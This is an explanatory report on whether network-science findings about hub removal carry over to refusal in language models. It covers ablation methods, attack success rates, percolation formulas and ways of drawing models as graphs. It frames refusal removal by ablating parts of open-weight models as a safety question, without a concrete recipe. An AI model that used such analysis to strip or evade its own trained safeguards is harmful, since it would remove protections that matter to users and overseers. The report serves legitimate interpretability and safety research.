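# Hub removal and the fragility of trained behaviors in neural networks

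## The question and the terms it needs

Network science studies systems as points and the links between them. One of its best-known results comes from *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási. A network where a few points hold most of the links tends to keep working when points fail at random, but tends to fall apart when someone removes the best-linked points first.

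A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is also a network, but its points are numerical units rather than computers or web pages. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and this trained behavior is called refusal. If refusal depends on a few internal parts, it might behave as networks with hubs do, surviving random damage to the model but failing when someone removes those parts. Whether it does must be tested by experiment, and the answer has some practical importance because anyone who has a copy of a model can remove parts of it.

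The analogy could easily fail. A model might have hubs that have nothing to do with refusal, or refusal might depend on a few parts with hardly any connections. Telling these cases apart requires terms from network science and from the study of model internals.

### Nodes, edges and hubs

Mathematically, a network is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. A hub is a node with a much higher degree than is typical.

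Air travel is an example of a network with hubs. In *The world-wide air transportation network*, Guimerà, Mossa and colleagues took one week of flight schedules from November 2000, made each of 3,883 cities a node, and drew an edge between any two cities linked by a non-stop passenger flight. Paris had 250 links and London 242, so both are hubs. Anchorage, Alaska, had 39.

The researchers then counted how many of the shortest routes between any two cities involve a change of planes in a given city. Anchorage came out slightly ahead of London on this count, for reasons of geography and politics. Alaska has many small airports, most of which connect only to one another, and Anchorage is their main link to the rest of the United States. Much of Alaska would lose that link if Anchorage closed, whereas many travelers could change in Paris or Frankfurt if London closed. Anchorage is a bottleneck,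 a node that some traffic cannot do without, however few connections it has. It is a bottleneck only for certain journeys, and its closure would not affect somebody flying from Madrid to Rome.

*Centrality anomalies in complex networks as a result of model over-simplification* (2019) examines how much anomalies like this one, in air and bus networks, result from the way researchers draw the graph. A simple graph treats a route with one flight a week the same as a route with dozens. Such simplification is a greater concern for neural networks, where researchers must decide for themselves what counts as a connection.

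### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two blocks, called components in this report. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for a pronoun can include information from the name it refers to. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately.

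Both kinds of block read the current vector and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the consequence out as a sum:

state after layer L = token vector + (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to L

The running total is called the residual stream. Each block's contribution stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. In principle, a researcher can therefore subtract one block's contribution and leave the other terms in place. In practice, the later blocks then read a different sum and may produce different outputs. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token.

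A neuron is one numerical unit inside a layer, and its value on a given input is its activation. Papers differ in which units they count as neurons, so "one percent of neurons" can mean quite different things from one paper to another. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts every row or column of the model's weight matrices, which gives 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts the entries of the running state, which gives 5,120 per layer in the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

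Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated topics. Much research has therefore moved to studying directions, which are fixed patterns across many units. A direction's strength on a given input is the projection of the model's state onto that pattern, calculated by multiplying the state and the pattern entry by entry and adding up the results. A direction that stands for something identifiable, such as a topic or a kind of request, is called a feature.

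To find features in bulk, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the states of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each state as a sum of only a few of them. Training balances keeping the reconstruction error small against keeping few features active. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary may never become active, and that autoencoders with different random starting points can arrive at different features. The features researchers find in a model therefore depend partly on the particular autoencoder they trained.

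### Where refusal comes from

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each block computes, and training adjusts them. The first and by far the longest phase is pretraining. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives large amounts of text, predicts each token from the ones before it, and is penalized more the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this objective favors declining a request, so a model that has only been pretrained will continue a recipe, a chemistry lecture or a threatening letter equally readily.

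Refusal comes from a later, much shorter phase of training. Developers show the model example conversations in which the assistant turns down harmful requests, and they reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. This phase adjusts the weights that pretraining produced. It probably leaves much of what the model learned about dangerous subjects in place and changes whether the model will output it. That gives some reason to suspect that refusal is a superficial change to the pretrained model, though even a short phase of training can alter a great many weights.

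Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers, so users can only exchange text with it. Others publish the weights, and anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware and read or overwrite any activation while it runs. Filters on the company's servers no longer apply, so the only safeguards left are those trained into the weights. Researchers need the same access to activations, so almost all removal studies use open-weight models.

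### Removing a part

To test whether a behavior depends on part of a network, researchers remove that part's contribution and see what changes. They call this ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it with lesion studies in neuroscience, which take a deficit after damage to a brain region as a sign that the region helped produce the behavior. The comparison obscures the fact that later layers still receive a number from the ablated part, so researchers have to choose what that number is.

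Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference collection of texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on a different input, such as a harmless request in place of a harmful one. The choice matters because zero is an arbitrary value to a model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a part's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

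Zero ablation can damage a model far more than mean ablation when the ablated part gives nearly the same output on every input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few activations that are far larger than the rest and vary little for their size. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) ablated them in a range of models and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. (A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among five equally likely tokens.) Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.13 on Wikipedia text before ablation. Setting the massive activations to zero raised it to 8,977, which means the model could barely predict text. Setting them to their average left it at 5.13. The model therefore depends on these activations being present but hardly on their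 variation, and zero ablation alone would have shown only the dependence on their presence.

Directions call for a different operation, because a direction has no single unit to switch off. Let x be the model's state and r a direction of length 1. The projection r·x measures how much of r the state contains, and subtracting that amount removes it:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

If a state is x = (2, 1) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, then r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of x along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves x′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Since r·x′ = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, the new state has no component along r. The component at right angles to r is unchanged.

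By contrast, deleting either neuron from the same state leaves part of the signal, because r runs across both neurons. Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, 1), whose projection onto r is 0.8, and setting the second to zero leaves (2, 0), whose projection is 1.2. In a real model, a direction can run across thousands of neurons. The same behavior can therefore look sturdy when neurons are deleted and fragile when one direction is deleted, so any answer to the opening question has to specify the kind of deletion.

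### Scoring the damage

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. For example, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) tested each of four open-weight models on 512 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the answers. The rate depends on the requests and the judge, so rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

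Incoherent output can also inflate this measure, as Siu and colleagues mention in passing. If an ablation reduces a model to babble, a careless judge may score some of the babble as compliance, and a test that only looks for the usual refusal phrases would record a complete success. A removal study therefore needs to measure general ability as well as refusal, for example by perplexity on ordinary text or the score on an exam-style test, so that readers can tell whether the ablation removed refusal or broke the model.

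A hub-removal experiment also needs a random-removal control, in which researchers apply the same ablation to an equal number of randomly chosen parts. This shows whether the damage depends on which parts they remove or only on how many. Ji and colleagues set 90 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero, 0.0072 percent of the total, and its scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual reasoning all fell to zero. When they removed 90 neurons at random, the knowledge score fell only from 0.713 to 0.706, so the damage depended on which neurons they removed.

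Random removal sometimes does more damage. In Qwen3-8B, the same control cut the mathematics score from 0.942 to 0.638, so a study cannot assume that random removal would have had no effect. Barez and colleagues recommend using random sets of matched size as a standard comparison, and testing other behaviors to see whether the effect is specific to the one under study.

### Hubs, bottlenecks and large activations

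The literature often treats three properties that can occur separately as one: having many connections, being indispensable to some behavior, and having a large activation. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) infers the second directly from the first. Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer that reads gene activity in cells instead of text, by switching off 4,065 features one at a time and drawing an edge from each to every later feature that changed by more than a set amount. The median feature had 284 edges and 72 features had more than 1,000. From these counts, Kendiukhov infers that a few hubs are "major computational bottlenecks".

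Edge counts cannot establish that, because a feature may slightly affect a thousand others without any output depending on it. Another experiment in the same paper points the other way. Removing three related features together had only about 59 percent of the sum of their separate effects, a sign that they overlap. Kendiukhov also suggests that the model may be fragile to the loss of its hubs, but none of the paper's experiments removes the hubs as a group.

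Activation size is also different from degree. An airport with heavy traffic on three routes still has a degree of three. A part with a large activation isn't necessarily indispensable, either. Llama-2-7B depends on its massive activations, but setting Phi-4's to zero raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would perform worse without them. Sun and colleagues were able to suppress such activations by changing the model's design, with no loss in language modeling.

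The same neurons can have more than one of these properties. When Zheng and colleagues removed one percent of a layer's neurons, choosing them by degree harmed general ability more than choosing them by activation, and both did far more harm than choosing at random. The 90 neurons that Ji and colleagues studied have large activations and are also a bottleneck. In this case, replacing their activations with average values did not rescue the model, so it must depend on how those activations vary from moment to moment. Ji and colleagues did not count the neurons' connections, so it is unknown whether they are hubs.

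Neither result is specific to refusal. A model that has lost every ability cannot write a refusal either, so those 90 neurons are, in a trivial sense, a bottleneck for refusal as well as everything else. The safety question concerns the parts whose removal stops the refusals but leaves the model's other abilities intact.

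## Why networks with hubs survive random loss and break under targeted loss

Albert and colleagues based their result on two artificial networks and two real ones. Both artificial networks had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so their mean degree was 4, but they differed in how the links were spread among the nodes.

The researchers built the first network, the homogeneous one, by linking pairs of nodes at random. Nearly every node has a degree close to the mean, and very high degrees are so unlikely that the network has no hubs. They grew the second network one node at a time and made each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Most nodes ended up with a few links and a handful with very many. The share of nodes with degree k is proportional to 1/k³, so nodes with 100 links are eight times as common as nodes with 200. Network scientists call this pattern a power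 law and a network that follows it scale-free. A power law is one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve or an exponential.

The researchers then deleted nodes either at random or by targeted removal. In targeted removal, they deleted the node with the highest degree, recalculated the degrees of the remaining nodes, and repeated the process.

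Random removal of 5 percent of the nodes left the average shortest path between two nodes of the scale-free network unchanged, while targeted removal of 5 percent doubled it. The largest connected cluster shrank slowly under random removal as single nodes dropped off, but targeted removal broke the network into small fragments once about 18 percent of the nodes were gone.

The two real networks broke sooner under targeted removal. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each standing for a separately run network such as an Internet provider's, fell apart after losing about 3 percent of its nodes. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart after the researchers removed 6.7 percent of the pages, starting with those that had the most outgoing links. Both networks kept a large connected cluster under high rates of random removal.

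Average path length can be misleading once a network has started to fragment. In *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, Crucitti, Latora and colleagues compare two graphs of five nodes. The first is connected and has an average path length of 1.3. The second is split, and its largest piece, a triangle, has an average path length of 1, so the split graph looks better by this measure. They propose instead averaging 1/distance over all pairs of nodes, counting a pair with no path between them as zero. The connected graph then scores 0.85 and the split one 0.3. When they repeated the removal experiments with this measure, they found the same contrast between random and targeted removal.

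### The condition for staying connected

Simulations show that hubs matter but do not explain the size of their effect. In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues worked out the point at which a network breaks into disconnected pieces under random removal. They learned after finishing that Molloy and Reed had derived the central condition in 1995 by a different method.

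The derivation concerns the giant component, the connected cluster that holds a fixed share of all nodes, however large the network. Whether a network has one depends on what happens when someone follows links outward from a node. A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a well-connected node, simply because such a node has more links to arrive by. If P(k) is the share of nodes with degree k, and ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree, then the probability of arriving at a node of degree k is kP(k)/⟨k⟩. The average degree of the nodes reached in this way is therefore

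sum over k of k × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. One of the links at each such node is the link just followed. If the average is exactly 2, each node leads on to one further node. Above 2, the number of nodes reached grows at every step, and below 2 the trail dies out. A giant component therefore exists when

⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > 2

This reasoning assumes that the links are random, apart from how many each node has, and that trails rarely loop back on themselves. Cohen and colleagues show that loops become negligible in a large network at the point of breakup, which is where the second assumption is needed.

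Now remove a share f of the nodes at random. Each link of a surviving node still leads somewhere with probability 1 − f. The mean degree falls to ⟨k⟩(1 − f), and the mean squared degree becomes ⟨k²⟩(1 − f)² + ⟨k⟩f(1 − f). Putting these into the condition, with the ratio set to exactly 2, gives

(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩)(1 − f) + f = 2

and solving for f gives

f = 1 − 1/(⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)

This is the critical fraction, the share of nodes whose removal makes the giant component vanish. A node reached by a link has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1 onward links on average, and a share 1 − f of them still lead to a surviving node. The network holds together as long as the product of these two numbers is more than 1, and at the critical fraction the product equals 1.

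Hubs raise the critical fraction because its formula contains squared degrees. A node with 100 links adds 100 to the sum of the degrees but 10,000 to the sum of their squares. In a power law where the share of nodes with k links falls as 1/k³ or more slowly, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows, and the critical fraction approaches 1. For the Internet, Cohen and colleagues took the exponent to be about 2.5, which makes the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes the ratio is about 100, so the giant component vanishes only after about 99 percent of the nodes have failed.

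### A wrong number for the homogeneous network

In the homogeneous network, ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² + ⟨k⟩, so the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/⟨k⟩. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives the same form. For a mean degree of 4, the critical fraction is therefore 0.75, but Albert and colleagues reported 0.28 for the same network. They found no substantial difference between removing nodes at random and removing them by degree.

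Random removal cannot produce both figures. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* to the paper in January 2001. In their review *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, Albert and Barabási use 1 − 1/⟨k⟩ as the critical fraction for random removal and describe a much lower one when the best-connected nodes are removed first.

The 0.28 is probably a figure for targeted removal. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues solved the case in which a node's chance of being removed depends on its degree. For a homogeneous network with a mean degree of 4, their equations give a critical fraction of about 0.36 under targeted removal. That calculation ranks the nodes once, at the start. Albert and colleagues ranked them again after every deletion, which usually does more damage for the same number of nodes removed and would lower the critical fraction toward 0.28.

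The main finding about scale-free networks doesn't depend on this number, but the correct value changes how to read an experiment. A network with no hubs has a critical fraction of about 0.75 under random removal and half that or less under targeted removal, because some of its nodes have seven or eight links and others have one. So if a model's highest-ranked neurons matter more than randomly chosen ones, that alone is weak evidence that the model has hubs. The size of the gap is more informative, since in a large scale-free network the critical fraction is close to 1 under random removal and below 0.2 under targeted removal.

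### Two networks with the same number of hubs

Hubs explain why a network survives random removal, but a network does not always break when its hubs are removed. Two hypothetical networks illustrate this. Both are very large, with a mean degree of 4, and hubs make up 1 percent of the nodes in each. They differ in how many links their ordinary nodes have.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
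| Degree of ordinary nodes (99%) | 2 | 3 |
| Degree of hubs (1%) | 202 | 103 |
| Mean degree ⟨k⟩ | 4 | 4 |
| ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ | 103 | 28.75 |
| Critical fraction, random removal | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Share of link ends attached to hubs | 50.5% | 25.75% |
| Onward links per node once the hubs are gone | 0.495 | 1.485 |

The two networks are almost equally sturdy by the formula for random removal. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, the sequel by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, includes a step that helps calculate the effect of deleting the hubs. Removing hubs also removes their links to ordinary nodes, so the ordinary nodes lose links at random. The probability of losing any one link equals the share of all link ends that belonged to hubs.

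In network A, hubs hold 50.5 percent of the link ends, so each link of an ordinary node survives their removal with probability 0.495. An ordinary node has two links, so a path that arrives by one can continue only by the other. Each node reached therefore leads to an average of 0.495 further nodes. Because this is below 1, the giant component breaks up into short chains, and the average node is in a chain of about three.

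After every hub in network B is deleted, each link of a remaining node survives with probability 0.7425. A node reached by one link has two others, which gives an average of 2 × 0.7425 = 1.485 onward links. Because this is above 1, the giant component survives and still contains about 96 percent of the remaining nodes.

A single round of hub removal may appear harmless and still use up most of a network's tolerance for further loss. Once its hubs are gone, B falls apart if another 33 percent of its nodes fail at random, compared with 96 percent when the hubs were there. *Optimization of Network Robustness to Waves of Targeted and Random Attacks* makes the same point about networks with two kinds of node.

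Real and simulated networks show the same dependence on ordinary nodes. Cohen and colleagues found that scale-free networks withstood targeted removal better when their minimum degree was higher, though a large enough attack still broke them. *Optimization of Robustness of Complex Networks* reports that the best design it found for withstanding both random failure and targeted removal has one very large hub, with all the other nodes having the same degree as each other. Because of those ordinary nodes, the network withstands targeted removal nearly as well as one where every node has the mean degree.

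The critical fraction also doesn't measure the damage that occurs before the network collapses. If half of A's nodes fail at random, only about 56 percent of the survivors are still in the giant component, and if 90 percent fail, about 11 percent are. Neither loss reaches the critical fraction, but most of the network's users would consider it broken well before 99 percent of its nodes had failed. This gradual decline would matter more than the final collapse for a behavior that needs most of a network to be working.

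The same data can make a network look fragile or robust, depending on whether researchers plot the fraction of nodes removed or the degree above which nodes are removed. Callaway and colleagues found that in one scale-free network, with an exponent of 2.7, deleting the 1 percent of nodes with the highest degree destroys the giant component, which makes the network look fragile. However, that deletion removes every node with more than 10 links, including anything resembling a hub. Other researchers had called the web robust because a giant component remained after they removed all pages above a set degree.

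### Whether real networks look like the model

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. They found strong evidence of a power law in only about 4 percent of them, and for most networks a log-normal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, fit the degrees as well or better. Voitalov and colleagues replied the same year, in *Scale-free networks well done*, that the test was too strict. They required a power law only among the highest degrees, allowed for deviations elsewhere, and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare.

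The dispute matters less for hub removal than it may seem, because the formula for random removal uses only the mean and the mean square of the degrees. Networks A and B each have only two distinct degrees, nothing like a power law, yet both withstand the random loss of more than 95 percent of their nodes. In practice, a few nodes with far more links than the rest are enough to give a network this kind of tolerance. A strict power law further implies that the critical fraction approaches 1 as the network grows, which no one can test directly on a finite network.

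A more damaging objection comes from how engineers build the internet, which Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) examined in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*. A router can handle a few very fast connections or many slow ones, but not many fast ones. The routers with the most links, or hubs, therefore tend to sit at the edge, where they gather traffic from homes and offices, while the core consists of fast routers with a modest number of links. Deleting a hub at the edge cuts off its local customers and leaves everyone else connected. The researchers also showed that networks with the same list of degrees can respond to hub removal in opposite ways, depending on how the links are arranged.

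This violates the formulas' assumption that links are random apart from the degrees. It does not fully refute the Internet result in Albert and colleagues, because each node in their map was a provider's whole network, not a single router. A large provider can have thousands of connections without any one machine carrying them all. But a list of degrees is not enough to tell whether a particular network is fragile, so someone has to test that network by removing its hubs.

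### Better ways to find the weak points

Degree is also only one way to rank nodes, and it can miss a bottleneck with few links, such as Anchorage. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 removal methods on 70 real networks. Each method deleted nodes until the largest cluster shrank to 10 percent of the network. Methods were scored by the area under the curve of cluster size, with the best method on each network set to 100. A higher score means the method took the network apart more slowly.

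Removing nodes by degree, with the ranking updated after each deletion, averaged 123 on social networks. On an email network from a European institution it scored 101, almost as good as the best. On technological networks it averaged 545, mostly because of roads and power grids, where few nodes have many links and degree barely distinguishes one node from another. On the North American road network it scored 1,118. A machine-learning method trained on optimally dismantled small networks had the lowest average over all 70 networks, about 113. Ranking nodes by how many shortest paths run through them, the measure that picks out Anchorage, did worse overall than ranking by degree, averaging 390 against 241.

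The same comparison gives some support to Doyle and colleagues. Removal by degree scored between 117 and 135 on three maps of the Internet where each node is a provider's network, and 154 on a map of individual routers. Degree is a somewhat poorer guide to the weak points among physical machines, though still a useful one.

No method was best in every case, and checking every possible set of nodes is impractical. Artime and colleagues note that finding the best set to delete from a network of only 50 nodes would mean testing about 10¹⁵ combinations. A network that survives the deletion of its top-ranked nodes may therefore still be fragile, because the ranking may have missed the nodes that mattered. If deleting a small set of nodes does break the network, that is enough to show it is fragile to the loss of that set.

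### Hubs in yeast

These studies all measure whether a network stays connected. Yeast offered an early way to test a separate question, whether hubs matter to what a network does. Proteins do much of their work by binding to one another, so biologists can draw a network in which each protein is a node and each known binding is a link. They can also delete the gene for a single protein and see whether the yeast cell lives.

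Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001), in *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, combined data on protein interactions with data on the effects of deletion, using a network of 1,870 yeast proteins joined by 2,240 interactions. About 93 percent of the proteins had five links or fewer, and deleting one killed the cell about 21 percent of the time. For the 0.7 percent with more than 15 links, the rate was about 62 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that hubs are essential because they hold the network together.

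The correlation is suggestive, but each yeast strain in the experiment lacks only one protein, while the theory concerns the loss of many hubs at once. Deleting a single hub from a network of nearly 2,000 proteins rarely breaks it into pieces, so it is unclear how fragmentation would explain the cell's death.

He and Zhang (2006), in *Why do hubs tend to be essential in protein networks?*, proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on the network fragmenting. They supposed that a small share of interactions, scattered at random, are vital to the cell, and that losing either partner in such an interaction is fatal. They estimated this share at about 3 percent. A protein with one link then has a 3 percent chance of taking part in a vital interaction, while a protein with 20 links has a chance of 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent. Hubs would be essential more often merely because they have more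 links.

Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008) tested both explanations and rejected them. They argue that most essential hubs belong to dense groups of proteins that carry out a vital task together. Being in such a group gives a protein many links and makes it essential, so neither property has to cause the other.

Hubs in yeast are more often essential, but probably not because of their connectivity, as was first thought. A study of a language model could run into the same problem. If neurons with many strong connections turned out to matter more for refusal, the reason might be the particular computation they take part in, and their connections might be a side effect of that.

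### Conditions for applying the result to neural networks

The result can apply to a language model only if the model has a well-defined graph. Almost every unit in one layer has some influence on almost every unit in the next, so counting every connection would give nearly all units the same degree. Hubs appear only after a researcher sets a minimum strength for connections, and a different cutoff can produce different hubs.

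The behavior would also have to depend on connectivity, as survival does in a food web, where a species that loses all its prey dies out. Albert and Barabási describe simulations by Solé and Montoya in which removing species, starting with the best connected, caused a wave of further extinctions. In the food web of Silwood Park in England, every remaining species was affected once about 16 percent had been removed.

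In other networks, function depends less closely on connectivity. Artime and colleagues point out that a network's function can break down before its structure does, and that the nodes that keep it connected aren't always the ones that matter most for the flow of information. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, tested whether language models diagnose faults in wireless networks more accurately when the evidence they cite is better connected. They represented each diagnosis as a graph of its cited evidence. Connectivity and accuracy had correlations of up to 0.67, but after the researchers accounted for the amount of data in each case, none of their six structural measures predicted which diagnoses were correct. In a separate simulation, the usual threshold formula still correctly predicted when the evidence graph would fragment.

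The residual stream gives us reason to doubt that refusal depends on connectivity, because it still connects the input to the output after a block or a neuron is deleted. A model that stops refusing after an ablation has probably lost a signal, and the network may still be fully connected. This resembles the loss of a bottleneck more than the breakup of a giant component.

Finally, the formulas assume that the remaining nodes keep working as before. Albert and Barabási warn that this is unrealistic for the Internet, where the loss of a major router sends its traffic to others that may not be able to handle it. In a model by Motter and Lai, which Artime and colleagues review, every node has a limited capacity, and the load of a failed node shifts to the rest. If nodes have little spare capacity, removing a single hub can bring down the whole network. In a language model, changes in the remaining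 parts could instead reduce the damage, because later layers can partly make up for a missing contribution. A formula based on fixed links would then predict more damage than occurs.

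## Drawing a neural network as a graph and finding its hubs

Researchers must choose the nodes, the edges and the cutoff, so one model can have many graphs, each with different hubs. Most published graphs use the model's weights, correlations between activations, or the effects of ablation.

| Edges drawn from | Typical nodes | Meaning of an edge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Units or features in different layers | One node can feed into the other | The connection may never be active |
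| Correlations | Neurons or attention heads | Both nodes tend to be active together | Both may respond to a common cause |
| Ablation effects | Features in different layers | Removing one node changes the other | The result depends on the test inputs and the cutoff |

A toy model shows how far these graphs can differ. Units A and B are in one layer and unit C is in the next. All three are active on French text, and C has a large weight from A but none from B. The weight graph has a single edge, from A to C. The correlation graph has three edges, because all the units are active on the same text. Deleting B has no effect on C, so the ablation graph also has only the edge from A to C. If C also has a large weight from a unit D that is active only on Sanskrit, the weight graph has an edge from D to C. The other two graphs have that edge only if the test texts include some Sanskrit.

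### Weights, correlations and effects

*Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) describes the weight graph in its simplest form, with units as nodes and weights as the connections between one layer and the next. Features can have a weight graph too. A sparse autoencoder stores two directions for each feature: an encoder direction, which detects the feature in the model's state, and a decoder direction, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) scores the connection from a feature f to a later feature g as

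s(f → g) = d · e

where d is the decoder direction of f and e is the encoder direction of g, both scaled to length 1. A score near 1 means that f adds almost exactly the pattern that g responds to. Researchers can calculate this without running the model on any text, but the score leaves out whatever the blocks between the two layers do to the state.

Correlation graphs come from neuroscience, where researchers link brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. Zheng and colleagues linked neurons within one layer in the same way and treated those with the highest degree as hubs. Neurons in the same layer have no weights between them, so an edge cannot mean that one neuron acts directly on the other.

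Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, drew a similar graph for attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention block. They kept a fixed share of the strongest similarities as edges, so the average degree was their choice and not a property of the model. They used gradients to estimate which heads matter most to the answers of Llama-3.2-3B. These heads tend to connect within one community of heads, unlike Anchorage, which matters because it links two groups of airports. A "bridge score" measures how evenly a head spreads its connections over communities, and it was at or below the median for 89.3 percent of the most important quarter of heads, compared with 36.9 percent of the rest.

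Ablation effects are closest to what a study of hub removal needs, but measuring them requires running the model again for every feature. Many researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients and draw them as an attribution graph. The method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) holds attention patterns fixed, so its edges miss any effect a feature has on where the model attends. It also considers only the 7,500 most influential features, and researchers often prune weak nodes and edges afterwards to make the graph readable. Each of these omissions can lower a feature's degree.

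Some graphs called "causal" are built without ablating any part of the model. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, built graphs of 64 features in GPT-2 Medium, a small early language model, with 226 to 260 edges each. They fitted the edges to the features' joint activity and calculated the effects of "ablation" within the fitted graph, without rerunning the model. The hubs they found belong to a statistical summary of activity, so removing those features from the model might have quite different effects from the ones calculated.

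A correlation graph takes much less computation to make than an ablation graph, so it would be a convenient substitute if the two agreed. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared them in Geneformer, the transformer that reads gene activity in cells, but the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether they agree. Between 91 and 95 percent of the features in later layers that changed under ablation also appeared in a graph of features that tend to be active together, and Kendiukhov concludes that the two methods validate each other. But this co-activation graph included 89 to 95 percent of all the features in those layers, so features picked at random would have matched it about as often.

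### A complete map of one layer

Kendiukhov's later map of Geneformer, from March 2026, is the most thorough ablation graph of this kind. It covers all 4,065 features at one layer that were active often enough to test. Kendiukhov ablated each one on 20 cells from a human leukemia cell line and used sparse autoencoders at three later layers to see which features changed. An edge connects two features if ablating the earlier one changed the later one by more than 0.5 standard deviations, up or down, and the change scored above 0.7 for consistency.

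This rule produced 1,393,850 edges. The mean number per feature was 343, the median was 284, and the maximum was 2,138. Eight features had no edges, and the 72 hubs with more than 1,000 edges made up 1.8 percent of all features. Half of the edges led to the nearest of the three later layers and 18 percent to the farthest.

Kendiukhov calls this distribution heavy-tailed and likens it to scale-free networks, but did not fit a power law to it. The degrees are certainly more unequal than chance would make them, since placing the same number of edges at random would give nearly every feature between 270 and 420. But the tail is short. The largest hub has about six times the mean degree, although the three later layers contain 13,824 features, enough for a hub with forty times the mean. In a scale-free network like the one Albert and colleagues grew, the largest hub has roughly fifty times the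 mean, and the best-linked pages on the web have hundreds or thousands of times the average number of links.

An exponential distribution with a mean of 343 would put about 220 of the 4,065 features above 1,000 edges, three times as many as Kendiukhov found. By that comparison, the distribution is skewed but hardly heavy-tailed. The counts don't look much like a power law either. Under a power law, the number of features above a given degree falls by the same factor each time the degree doubles. Here, 759 features have more than 500 edges and 72 have more than 1,000, a drop by a factor of about 10.5. Another drop of that size would leave about seven features above 2,000 edges, but there are only two. With so few features at the top, this is only weak evidence against a power law.

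The edge counts also give little support to Kendiukhov's untested inference that Geneformer may be fragile to the loss of its hubs. Judging by the degrees Kendiukhov lists for the top 20 features, the 72 hubs hold only 6 or 7 percent of all edges. The hubs held half of the link ends in the hypothetical network that fell apart without them. Deleting all 72 from the Geneformer graph would reduce the average number of edges arriving at a later feature from about 101 to about 94. The model might still depend on the hubs, for example if their effects are much stronger than other features' effects.

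### What overlapping effects mean

Kendiukhov did remove smaller sets of related features together. For three features A, B and C, the ratio of the combined effect to the sum of the single effects is

R = |effect of removing A, B and C| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

where each effect is the change in a later feature. If the effects simply add up, R is 1. In 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the median ratio was 0.74. In seven sets of three, it averaged 0.59. So if each feature has an effect of 1 on its own, removing two has an effect of about 1.5 and removing three about 1.8.

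Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, meaning that each feature carries much of the same information as the others. But features that back each other up would give an R above 1. If either of two features can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing and removing both changes a great deal, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects. If the two features are instead links in a chain, removing either one breaks the chain and removing the second does no further damage, so R is 0.5.

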